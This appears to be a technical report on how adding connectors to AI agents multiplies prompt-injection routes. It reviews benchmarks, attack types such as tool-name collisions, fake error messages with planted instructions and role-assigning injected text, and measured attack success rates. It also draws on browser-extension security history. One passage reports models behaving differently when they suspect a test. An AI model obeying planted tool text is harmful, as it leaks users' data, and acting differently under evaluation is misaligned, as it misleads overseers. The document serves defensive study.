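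These averages cannot show whether the number of real chains grows slowly as tools are added, because they provide only one data point. Linear, quadratic and cubic curves can all pass through that point, yet for an application with 100 tools they would predict about 240, 480 and 960 chains. The applications also do different jobs, so one with more tools may have more chains because it runs more commands. To measure growth, researchers would need to take one application, add its tools one at a time in many orders, and count the chains after each addition.

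### Separating sessions

If flows multiply within a session, dividing the tools between sessions should sharply reduce the number of flows. In the five-connector example, moving mail to its own session leaves four flows among the other four connectors and one in the mail session, for a total of five instead of eighteen. The user keeps every connector and loses only the ability to use mail with the others in one task.

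One mail flow remains because mail has all three abilities by itself. If the user also turned off sending in the mail session, the total would fall to four. Turning off sending without separating the sessions would leave twelve flows, because strangers' emails could still reach the message sender and the web tool. For this set of connectors, separating the sessions removes more flows than turning off sending does.

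The benefit depends on keeping text from crossing between sessions. If the agent saves an email attachment to a folder that another session reads, the planted text has crossed. ChainFuzzer looked for this kind of indirect link through files and databases. Planted text could also cross through a memory that the host shares across conversations, or through a user who pastes an email into the other session.

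### Restricting combinations

A host can also allow all the tools in one session and forbid certain sequences. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes a table that specifies, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the agent may use the second after the first. Each entry is "allow", "deny" or "audit". The proposal is theoretical, and the table would be laborious to write for a large set of tools. An agent with 50 tools needs about 2,450 entries, not counting repeated use of the same tool, and adding one more tool requires another 100.

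Rules about pairs also block legitimate actions. Forbidding the agent to send anything after it reads private data would stop every three-step leak, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a file at the user's request. To distinguish the two cases, the host has to track whether untrusted text entered the session earlier.

Attaching a policy to each tool requires much less work. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each tool's policy states how sensitive its data is, whether it sends data out and where it may run. Before a session starts, the system merges the policies of all requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can tighten the merged policy but never relax it. If the policies conflict, the session does not start.

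The system merges the whole set at once because some conflicts appear only when three or more tools are combined. Suppose one tool can run in network zone A or B, another in B or C, and a third in A or C. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone works for all three.

Schneider and colleagues tested the system on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out.

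| Combination | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These percentages measure how restrictive the system is, not how many attacks it prevents, and they depend on the policies the researchers wrote. The default mode would be hard to use because it blocked the email policy in combination with every other policy, so an agent that sends email could do little else in the same session. Schneider and colleagues accept that their approach limits what an agent can do, and suggest splitting long tasks into smaller chains.

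The system also tracks data while the agent works. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads public documents and then queries employees' salaries, which the policy allows. When it later tries to upload a file to a cloud service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. The restriction applies to the whole session, so the agent could not have uploaded even a harmless public document at that point.

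*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restriction to each piece of data instead. Every value carries a list of the places it may go, and when a tool combines several values, the result may go only where all of them could. A summary of a confidential document therefore stays confidential, even though the summarizing tool could have sent other text anywhere. ChainCaps runs as a relay between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changes. It relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and it covers only data movements that the relay can detect.

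A warning at installation would interfere less with the agent's work. Wang and colleagues propose a checker that compares the agent's combined capabilities before and after the user adds a skill. It blocks the installation if the skill completes a critical forbidden combination and warns the user if the combination is less serious. The check takes under a millisecond.

This checker reacts only the first time a combination becomes possible. With the three labels in the five-connector example, it would flag the message sender, which completes the first flow, but not mail, which raises the total from four to eighteen. Wang and colleagues include a second mode that lists every risky pair the new skill would form with installed skills. For flows that need three connectors, a checker would also have to report the increase in *u* × *p* × *x*.

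## Do more connectors make attacks succeed more often?

A dangerous flow gives an attacker a route, but the model still has to follow it. For one planted text and one flow, the chance of harm is a product:

**P(harm) = P(the flow exists) × P(the agent reads the text) × P(the model completes the attack)**

Each term is conditional on the events in the earlier terms having happened. The flow probabilities for random sets of connectors covered only the first term. In Zhao and colleagues' ten-chain test, every flow existed and the text always reached the model, so the test measured only the last term.

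A new connector can change any of the three terms. The agent's first outbound tool can raise the first term from 0 to 1. A mail connector that the agent checks every morning affects the second term more than a file store that it opens once a month. The third term can change because the new tool's description competes with other descriptions for the model's attention, or because the tool brings in a kind of content that the model handles badly.

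### Attacks that use the other tools

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 2,000 attacks, using 65 tasks and 405 tools. The attacker runs a malicious MCP server and can plant text in outside sources, but can't alter the model or the user's request. The tools actually run, so the results don't depend on simulated output.

Some of the benchmark's twelve types of attack require the agent to have a legitimate tool for the same job. In a name collision, the attacker gives the malicious tool the legitimate tool's name plus an ending such as "_v1", so that the agent might call the wrong one. In preference manipulation, the attacker copies the legitimate tool's description and adds praise for the malicious tool's quality.

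Other attacks can work alone. A malicious tool can request an input it does not need, such as the name of the model running the agent. It can also return a false error message with instructions the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. In a "tool transfer", one tool is falsely labeled as replaced by another, and the second tool carries out the harmful action.

The benchmark's formal definitions of attacks through names and descriptions include both benign and malicious tools, while its definitions of attacks through inputs and results include only malicious ones. Comparing these two groups would mix the effect of the benign tools with the effect of the attack type. To isolate the effect of the benign tools, a tester has to run the same attack with and without them.

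The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable, which they attributed to those models being better at calling tools and following instructions. They also scored how well agents completed the user's task during an attack, and combined safety and performance in a measure called Net Resilient Performance. An agent that never calls a tool would resist most of these attacks but complete few of the tasks.

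MCPTox, another benchmark from 2025, covers a narrower range of attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tests only malicious instructions in tool descriptions, using cases that a language model wrote.

### Where the planted text appears

Earlier tests usually planted the attack text in the result of the agent's first tool call. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied which call's result contained it. The study ran 20 tasks, such as reading a calendar or deleting data, once per position on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the input of a tool that takes an action.

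The attack success rate fell from 60% when the text was planted at the first tool call to 20% at the second, 10% at the third and 0% at the fourth and fifth. This decline may not reflect growing resistance, because the agent often finished before it reached the planted text. That happened in most runs at the second and third positions, and the fourth and fifth were outside the normal sequence because each task needed only three tool calls.

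| Position of planted text | Attack succeeded | Agent got that far but did not obey | Agent stopped earlier | Success among runs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second call | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third call | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The last column still falls, but seven runs are too few to establish a trend. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had actually called the poisoned tool first. The clearest result is therefore about the second term of the product. An attacker gains little from a tool that the agent seldom reaches, so two connectors that add the same number of flows can add different amounts of risk if the agent uses one in every task and the other rarely.

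Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks started there. An attacker who knew about this defence would plant text in later results instead.

The wording of the planted text mattered too. When the text was planted at the first call, a plain request succeeded in 25% of runs and one that assigned the model a new role succeeded in 75%. Comparing these two rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.004, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if wording had no effect. Rashidi found no significant difference, but compared each wording only with an authoritative-sounding one.

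Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model, had a 0% success rate at every position. The model resisted some of the attacks, but it also made few tool calls and so didn't read some of the planted text. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the user's work the agent completed.

The length of the tool list can also matter. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack tuned for an agent with three tools failed against one with twenty until the attack was retuned.

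### How often attacks succeed against recent models

Anthropic's system cards for its models give some of the most detailed figures, separated by type of tool, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. The table gives rates without those safeguards. VentureBeat is the source for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Opus 4.6's rates on coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface). *Prompt Injection Robustness* is the source for Opus 4.6's browser rate and for Claude Mythos Preview.

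| Model, 2026 | Type of tool | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Computer use | Single attempts | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Computer use | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Browser | 148 scenarios | 80.41% |
| Mythos Preview, April | Computer use | Single attempts | 0.43% |
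| Mythos Preview, April | Browser | 148 scenarios | 0.68% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Coding | Single attempts | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Browser | Attempts, ten in each of 129 environments | 31.5% |

For Opus 4.6, attack success varied greatly with the type of tool. Adding a browser connector to a coding agent built on that model might have moved it from a setting where attacks failed to one where most scenarios contained a successful attack. The rows use different scenarios and counting methods, so they don't measure the connector's effect exactly.

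Safeguards outside the model reduced attack success unevenly. They cut Opus 4.6's rate from 80.41% to 7.43% in the browser, but only from 78.6% to 57.1% in computer use over 200 attempts. For Opus 4.8, they cut the rate in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%.

Attack success rates were lower again for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

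No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the one-sided 95% limit, treating the scenarios as a random sample). The 720 failed attempts against newer Claude models that Willison described would lower that limit to 0.4%, but only for attacks like those tested.

These figures are a large improvement on 2025. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models reached 92%. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks appear to be different, so comparing 33.6% with 2.0% would not reliably measure progress. The change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is better evidence because both faced the same 148 browser scenarios.

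The 2025 series also shows that a success rate for one attempt can't simply be scaled up to a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, well above the measured 63%. In some cases almost every attempt evidently fails, while in others an attack succeeds quickly. For the same reason, a rate for fifteen attempts can't simply be scaled down to one.

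The number of attempts depends partly on the connector. An outsider can send a mail connector a new message every day, but may get only one chance through a web page that the agent visits once. Two tools that read untrusted input can therefore carry different risks over a year, even if a single attempt is equally likely to succeed through either one.

Attack success rates have also varied widely between companies' models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 rates of 10.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

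Newer models are not always more resistant to attacks. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but did much worse in browser tests, although the two tests used different environments. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Switching models may therefore change the success rate even if the connectors stay the same, so users who switch should look for new measurements.

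### An experiment with and without one connector

None of these results isolates the effect of adding one connector. To measure that, a tester would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the connector, and let the attacker adapt to each setup.

The issue reader, file store and message sender from the earlier five-connector example would make a good starting point because they already form one complete flow. Adding the web tool creates three more. If the original agent had no complete flow, its success rate would be zero by construction, and the experiment would mostly confirm that the new connector had completed one.

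The experiment could run as follows:

1. The tester fixes the model version, host and settings, then writes tasks that the agent can complete with its original connectors. Some tasks are for tuning the attack and the rest are for scoring it.
2. The tester prepares three versions of the agent. One has the original connectors, one also has the web tool, and one has a harmless connector in place of the web tool, with equally long descriptions and as many tools.
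3. The attacker gets the same time and number of practice runs against each version, and may plant text anywhere an outsider could write. In the version with the web tool, that includes web pages.
4. The attacker freezes the attack for each version. The tester then runs the scoring tasks in random order, using a test account and harmless marker data.
5. For each run, the tester records whether the agent read the planted text, whether it tried to send the marker data, whether the data arrived and whether the agent completed the user's task.

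The difference in attack success rate between the agent with the web tool and the agent with the harmless connector measures the effect of the web tool's abilities, while the difference between the agent with the harmless connector and the original agent measures the effect of a longer tool list. Attacks need to be tuned separately for each setup, because an attack that failed only for lack of tuning would make the added connector look safer than it is.

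Runs without an attack would provide a baseline for task success. The tester should also include some tasks that need the web, since the connector's benefit wouldn't show up otherwise. It's better to report harm and task success separately, because a combined score could hide a trade-off between them.

The number of runs depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. For two versions with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation is:

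***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²**

Here *n* is the number of runs for each version. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

***n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140**

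The two main versions would therefore need about 2,280 runs, and all three would need about 3,420.

| Rate without the connector | Rate with it | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,670 |

With 20 runs per version, the number Rashidi used for each position, a tester would see an average of 0.4 successful attacks at a 2% success rate and 0.8 at a 4% rate. About 30% of such experiments would have no successful attacks in either version, and most of the rest would have only one or two in total, too few to tell the rates apart. As models become more resistant, testers need more runs to detect a doubling of the risk.

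The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. Suppose the tester runs each of 114 tasks ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 2,170 runs per version. Using the same tasks for each version offsets some of this increase, because differences between tasks partly cancel out. Adding new tasks generally gives more information than repeating old ones.

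Testing small models can be inexpensive. Rashidi's 460 trials cost less than $0.36 in total and took about 25 minutes, so 2,280 runs at the same price would cost under $2. Tests with longer tasks, a frontier model and a skilled attacker would cost far more, and the attacker's tuning time would probably be the largest expense.

The result would apply only to one agent, one set of tasks and one level of attacker skill. Repeating the experiment with another starting set of connectors would test whether the web tool's effect depends on which connectors the user already has. If it does, a single "risk added" figure in a store listing would mislead some users.

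### When flow counts and success rates disagree

A low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. If an attacker targets 10,000 agents and 0.1% of the attempts succeed, about ten victims lose data. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which agents will fail, because sending another email costs almost nothing.

The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each successful attack does. A connector that reads medical records could have the same measured rate as one that reads a public calendar. Model tests don't cover attackers who bypass the model, as in the Mittwald breach.

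Models may also behave differently in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those audits cover behaviour in general, so the figure can't be used to correct an injection rate. However, a model that suspects a test might be warier of planted text than of an ordinary email.

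Counting flows has the opposite weakness: it can make a resistant model look much more exposed than it is. In the five-connector example, adding mail raises the number of flows from four to eighteen. Suppose an attacker tries each flow once and has a 0.5% chance of success on each. The chance of at least one success depends on whether the flows fail independently:

| Success rate on each flow | Four flows, independent | Eighteen flows, independent | Any number of flows, fully linked |
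|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 34% | 85% | 10% |

"Fully linked" means that if the model resists on one flow, it resists on all of them. Real flows probably fall in between, since they share a model but differ in tools and content. Under these assumptions, adding mail raises the chance of a leak by at most 6.6 percentage points for the resistant model. For the weaker model, the same fourteen flows could add about 51 points.

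The flow count is the same for both models, so it can't show whether the increase in risk is small or large. It still shows what an attacker could reach if the model failed to resist an attack. An analyst should therefore report the count alongside a measured attack success rate, with the model version, type of tool, number of attempts and test date.

How much to rely on the attack success rate depends on the harm a successful attack could do. If a leak would expose a company's entire customer database, removing the flow is safer than relying on a model that resisted every attack in a test. A low, recently measured rate may justify keeping the connector if the worst outcome is a misplaced draft that the user can delete.

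## What browser plugins and extensions showed about permissions and isolation

Browser makers have tried both containing and removing risky add-ons, starting with plugins such as Flash and Java. A plugin ran with the same rights as any other program the user started, so a flaw in one could expose the user's files as well as the open web page. Most plugins connected to the browser through the Netscape Plug-in API (NPAPI), a 1990s interface that gave the browser little control over them.

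### How browsers retired plugins

Google first put Flash in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach even after an attacker takes control of it. The old plugin interface, NPAPI, made this impractical, so Google and Adobe spent more than two years moving Flash to a new one. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) reported that the change cut Flash crashes by about 20%, but gave no figures for attacks. Mwobensmith's *FP sandbox*, a set of informal notes on Mozilla's wiki, credits a Flash sandbox with stopping large classes of attacks, though only in the configurations the sandbox covered.

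Browsers also stopped running plugins automatically. Under click-to-play, the page shows a blank space until the user chooses to run the plugin. HP's researchers encountered no serious Java zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) in 2014 and credited click-to-play, according to ADTmag (2015). Microsoft instead announced in August 2014 that Internet Explorer would start blocking outdated plugins. It noted that Java had made up 84.6% to 98.5% of monthly detections of exploit kits (packages that try known flaws on visitors to a web page) in 2013.

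Java attacks then declined sharply. Microsoft (2016) reported that Java applets made up almost half of the malicious objects it detected on web pages in some quarters of 2014, but were negligible by the end of 2015. Several changes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Java began requiring digital signatures by default in January 2014, seven months before Internet Explorer's change. In 2015, Microsoft launched its Edge browser without Java support and Chrome dropped NPAPI. Microsoft attributed the continuing decline to these browser changes together.

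Flash rose to between 93.3% and 99.2% of Microsoft's detections. Paganini (2015), in *Almost 90% of Java black hats migrate to softer footling Flash targets*, reported that Microsoft's security team saw attackers shift their focus to Flash. The percentages alone cannot establish this shift. If a browser blocks 50 Java attacks while 50 Flash attacks continue, Flash's share rises from 50% to 100% with no additional attacks. Measuring the effect of removing a connector would therefore require the number of incidents as well as each connector's share.

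Google decided in 2013 to withdraw NPAPI completely, describing it in *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (Chromium Blog, 2013) as a leading cause of hangs, crashes and security incidents. Usage fell well before support ended. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) reported that Java's monthly launch rate in Chrome dropped from 8.9% to 3.7% in thirteen months, and Google Earth's from 9.1% to 0.1%. By then, Chrome blocked all but a few popular plugins unless the user allowed them on a particular site.

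Flash lasted until the end of 2020. Google's *Flash and Chrome* reported that more than 90% of it loaded behind the scenes for purposes such as page analytics, so Chrome could block much of it with little effect on users. Websites were also replacing it. Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017) reported that the share of daily desktop users who visited a site with Flash had fallen from over 80% to 17% in three years. Mozilla (2016) found that Firefox's plugin crash rate dropped as sites moved away from Flash, so blocking explains only part of the improvement.

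Attackers turned away from Flash while researchers were still finding many flaws in it, so a count of known flaws would have missed the improvement. The security company Recorded Future found that only three of the ten most exploited vulnerabilities of 2017 were in Flash, a steep decline from earlier years. Researchers identified 63 Flash vulnerabilities that same year, 57 of them critical.

None of these figures isolates the effect of permanently removing plugins. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days that Google's threat researchers tracked in 2025. That was a marked drop from 2021 and 2022, but Flash had already gone by then, so its removal does not explain the timing. Charrier and colleagues credit improvements in browser security and add that attackers have also become harder to observe.

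### Chrome's extension design and its first test

Extensions needed a different solution, because users wanted them to read and change web pages. In 2010, Firefox extensions ran with the user's full rights and could read any file or start any program. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than full rights. It also found that 76% used more powerful programming interfaces than necessary, which made it difficult to reduce their rights.

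Their alternative became Chrome's extension system. It assumes that the developer is honest but makes mistakes, and that the attacker is a website. It has three main protections:

- **Declared permissions:** each extension lists the websites and browser functions it needs, and an attacker who takes it over cannot add to the list.
- **Separated components:** a "content script" reads and changes web pages but cannot use the browser's sensitive functions. A "core" holds the permissions and stays away from pages. The two communicate by messages.
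- **Isolated worlds:** a content script and a web page work on the same page content but have separate variables and functions, so the page cannot tamper with the script's code.

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones. They tampered with each extension's network traffic, traced outside data through its source code and built attacks to verify the flaws they found. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. Popular extensions did no better than the random ones (22 of 50 had flaws, against 18).

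| Protection | What it should prevent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated worlds | A website taking over a content script | Only 3 of 100 extensions had a flawed content script |
| Separated components | A hijacked content script using the core's permissions | Would have worked fully in 38 of 61 extensions |
| Permissions | A flawed core giving the attacker every browser power | Kept the severity below "high" in 15 of 27 extensions |

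Isolated worlds worked best. Six extensions had inserted untrusted data into a page as HTML, which can contain scripts. Isolation made those scripts run with the website's rights, so the mistake endangered the website but not the content script.

Separating the components helped less, because few attacks came through the content script. Of the 50 flaws in cores, 44 arose because the core fetched scripts or data over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same Wi-Fi network could alter them. To test the separation, Carlini and colleagues supposed that an attacker had taken over content scripts that had no flaw allowing it. In 4 of 61 extensions, the attacker could have used all the core's permissions, and in another 19, some of them. AdBlock's core, for example, let the content script choose from a set of functions by name, but the lookup also accepted the name of a built-in function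 that runs any code.

Permissions limited the damage in just over half of the 27 extensions with flawed cores, but they did not predict which extensions had flaws. Those 27 requested permissions at a lower rate than the other 73, although the difference could be due to chance. A permission list therefore indicates how much harm a flaw could do, but gives little indication of how likely a flaw is.

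Advice to developers was not enough, since 31 of the extensions had at least one flaw that came from ignoring one of two simple safety practices. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning unencrypted scripts and scripts embedded in HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. Banning embedded scripts would have broken 79% of the extensions until their developers moved those scripts into separate files. Chrome later made a version of these bans mandatory for extensions that used its new features.

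### Unused permissions and weak warnings

Permissions limit damage only if developers request few of them. *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions* (Rana and Nagda, 2014) compared the permissions that 9,558 Chrome extensions requested with the ones their code used. Almost half requested more than they used. About 70% of these had one extra permission, and fewer than 200 had four or more. The comparison relied on an automatic search of the code, so it may have missed some legitimate uses.

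An unused permission does no harm while the extension's developer is honest and in control, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the extension or steals the developer's account can use it. The same is true of connectors whose credentials allow actions that their tools don't offer.

Chrome also shows users an extension's permissions before installation, so in theory they can reject one that requests too much access. *Botnet in the Browser* (Perrotta and Hao, 2017) cites earlier studies in which most users trusted software that seemed reputable or popular, and some did not understand the risks. The paper did not test users itself, but its attacks suggest why a permission warning is hard to interpret. One of its extensions replaced Facebook's page with a phishing page while the address bar and security lock still showed the real site. That attack needs only permission to change web pages, which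 many useful extensions also need.

### What Manifest V3 changed

Every Chrome extension has a manifest, the file that lists its permissions. Manifest V3, Google's most recent major revision of the extension rules, requires an extension to include all the code it runs, so a publisher can no longer pass the store's review and then load new scripts from a server. V3 also stops most extensions from blocking network requests with their own code. Instead, they give the browser a list of blocking rules. Makers of ad blockers criticized this change, and Firefox's version of V3 still lets extensions block requests with their own code.

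V3 left the extension's central power alone. With permission for a site, an extension can still read and change everything on its pages.

*Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) measured the effect by converting malicious extensions from the previous version to V3 and running them. It found considerable security improvements, but some of the extensions still behaved maliciously. 290 of the extensions (56%) could function under V3 with one addition to the manifest, a declaration of the files that web pages may load. A working extension is not necessarily still harmful, so 56% is not the share of attacks that survived.

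The experiment also used attacks written for the old rules, and attackers have since adapted to the new ones. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) documents extensions with generative AI themes that misuse interfaces and settings V3 permits.

The ban on outside code would help with connectors that run on the user's computer, where a reviewer could inspect a fixed package. A remote connector could not comply, because all its code runs on the publisher's server.

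### CrossFire: one extension using another's powers

Chrome's design was meant to protect extensions from websites. Older Firefox extensions also needed protection from one another. They shared a single JavaScript namespace, the set of names by which code finds functions and variables, so any extension could call another's functions or change its variables. They could also use the browser's most powerful interfaces, including those for files and the network.

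*CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan et al., 2016) showed that a malicious extension could exploit this without making any suspicious calls itself. For example, it could pass a web address to a benign extension's download function, which would fetch the file. The benign extension is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

An attack is possible when the following condition holds:

***A* ⊆ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ**

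- *A* is the set of capabilities the attack needs.
- *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets of capabilities that each of the *n* installed extensions leaks to the others.
- ∪ combines the sets, and ⊆ means that everything in *A* is also in the combined set.

Under this rule, the effect of adding an extension depends on which capabilities the others already leak. Suppose an attack needs to download a file silently and then run it. The researchers found a silent download in the extension FlashGot, and a way to run programs in both Firebug and Greasemonkey. Counting only those three leaks, adding Firebug to a browser that has FlashGot completes the attack. Adding Greasemonkey afterwards provides no new capability, but removing Firebug would then no longer stop the attack. As extensions accumulate, the number of distinct leaked capabilities therefore levels off, while the number of ways to carry out an attack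 can keep growing.

The researchers' program, also called CrossFire, traced paths through an extension's code from shared names to sensitive operations. Nine of the ten most downloaded older-style extensions had exploitable leaks. In a random sample of 323 from the top 2,000, the program reported 351 leaks, and manual checks confirmed 255. Of these, 169 allowed network access, 40 allowed file access and 7 allowed code execution. The leaks were concentrated in a minority of extensions. Across the whole top 2,000, the program reported no leaks in at least half of the extensions and 238 in a single extension.

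A graduate student with less than a year's experience of writing Firefox extensions needed about six minutes on average to turn a report of a leak into a working attack. The researchers also wrote a harmless test extension that secretly used the popular extension NoScript to open a web address, and it passed Mozilla's human review.

They did not estimate how many users had a set of extensions that would allow a given attack, because that would require a large survey of which extensions people run together. The same information is missing for connectors.

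Mozilla's Jetpack development kit already offered a partial solution by isolating an extension's modules and restricting their access to powerful interfaces. Buyukkayhan and colleagues adapted CrossFire to analyze all 1,028 Jetpack extensions in Mozilla's store and found eight leaks in five extensions. That is about 0.008 leaks per extension, compared with 0.79 in the random sample. Isolation probably explains much of the difference, but the Jetpack extensions may also have been simpler. Only 12% of the top 2,000 extensions used Jetpack in October 2014, and some of those mixed it with the older interfaces.

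Mozilla's head of product for Firefox conceded that the researchers were right, according to CMSWire. Firefox 57 then replaced the older extensions with WebExtensions, a model that Bhavaraju, Smith and Zhang examine in *Security Analysis of Firefox WebExtensions*. Each WebExtension has its own namespace and declared permissions. To use another extension's abilities, it must send a message, and the other extension must have code that accepts outside messages. A careless developer can still expose an ability through that code, but defining a function is no longer enough to expose it. Extensions can also still affect each other through web pages, since one can read what another has written into a page they both modify.

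### From a shared namespace to a shared context

An agent's context resembles Firefox's old namespace because every connector adds to it and can affect how the agent uses the others.

| | Older Firefox extensions | Connectors in one agent session |
|---|---|---|
| What they share | A JavaScript namespace | The model's context |
| How one uses another's power | It calls a function or changes a variable | Its text leads the model to call the other's tool |
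| Which powers it can use | Those that the other's code leaks | Potentially any tool in the session |
| Who can attack this way | The publisher of an installed extension | A connector's publisher, or an outsider whose text the agent reads |
| Reliability | Works if the leaky extension is present | Varies with the model, the wording and the run |
| Remedy | Separate namespaces and explicit messages | No equivalent within one context |

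Permissions protect less when connectors share an agent. In Chrome, an attacker who takes over one extension gets only that extension's permissions. In an agent, text that arrives through one connector can influence calls to all the others, so an attacker may be able to use their combined permissions, as in CrossFire's formula. Removing a permission from one connector therefore helps only if no other connector grants it.

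Firefox could divide its namespace because the JavaScript engine looks up each exact name in a defined scope, and code outside that scope can't reach functions defined in it. A model's context has no such scopes, so planted text can refer to a tool by name, by description or by hinting at a task. A host can mark where each connector's text begins and ends, but the model still has to interpret the markers, so the host can't enforce them as a boundary.

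Chrome's ban on embedded scripts would have prevented 20 of the 50 core flaws that Carlini and colleagues found, because a browser can distinguish a script from ordinary text. The ban does not transfer to agents, because a planted instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

The closest equivalent to separate namespaces would be to give each connector its own model and context and allow only restricted messages between them. A free-text summary could carry instructions across, but a message limited to a date or a number leaves almost no room for them. Chrome extensions suggest that many developers would make the messages too permissive. Google required every extension to separate its components, yet in 23 of 61 extensions the messages would have let a hijacked content script misuse the core's permissions.

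Isolation would also remove more useful functionality from agents than it did from browsers. Buyukkayhan and colleagues did not know whether Firefox's shared namespace served any legitimate purpose, but people often install an agent's connectors in order to combine them. A user who asks an agent to turn an email into a calendar entry needs text from one connector to affect a call to another. The context also holds private text that the agent has already read, so disconnecting the mail connector mid-session would leave those emails available to the model.

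Another difference is that a JavaScript function runs whenever another extension calls it, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction. That protects users but makes leaks harder to find. CrossFire analysed the code of most extensions in under a second, but testing whether a model will follow a planted instruction requires repeated live runs.

Click-to-play would be easier to copy. A host could leave a connector's description out of the context until the user turns the connector on for a particular task, since approval at each call comes too late to keep out a poisoned description.

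Sandboxes also remain useful for a connector's code. A connector that runs on the user's computer is an ordinary program, so it is more like a browser plugin than a modern browser extension. Code editors often host agents, and Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues (2024), in *Developers Are Victims Too*, found that the editor VS Code ran all its extensions in one process outside its sandbox, without a permission system. They identified suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,880 extensions. A sandbox could stop a malicious connector from reading the user's private keys directly, but the connector's description could still lead the model to read them with another connector's tool.

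## Which extension review regimes worked

A store's review regime consists of the checks it applies to extensions before listing, at updates and after release, and its power to remove them. The regime determines which extensions reach the browser and how long harmful ones stay available, while permissions and isolation limit what an extension can do once it is there.

A review regime works well if it catches most harmful extensions before release, removes the rest quickly, exposes few users in the meantime and places little burden on honest developers. Stores publish few figures on any of these. Most independent evidence concerns Chrome's store, with much less on Mozilla's.

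### What each stage can catch

| Stage | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Known offenders who return under the same name | New accounts, stolen accounts and honest publishers who sell |
| Automated analysis | Known malicious code, banned functions, deliberately obscured code | Code that waits before acting or resembles a normal feature |
| Human review | Features that don't fit the stated purpose | Harm hidden in long or disguised code |
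| Signing | Files that someone altered after approval | Harm already in the file when the store signed it |
| Re-review when permissions grow | An update that requests new powers | Misuse of powers the extension already has |
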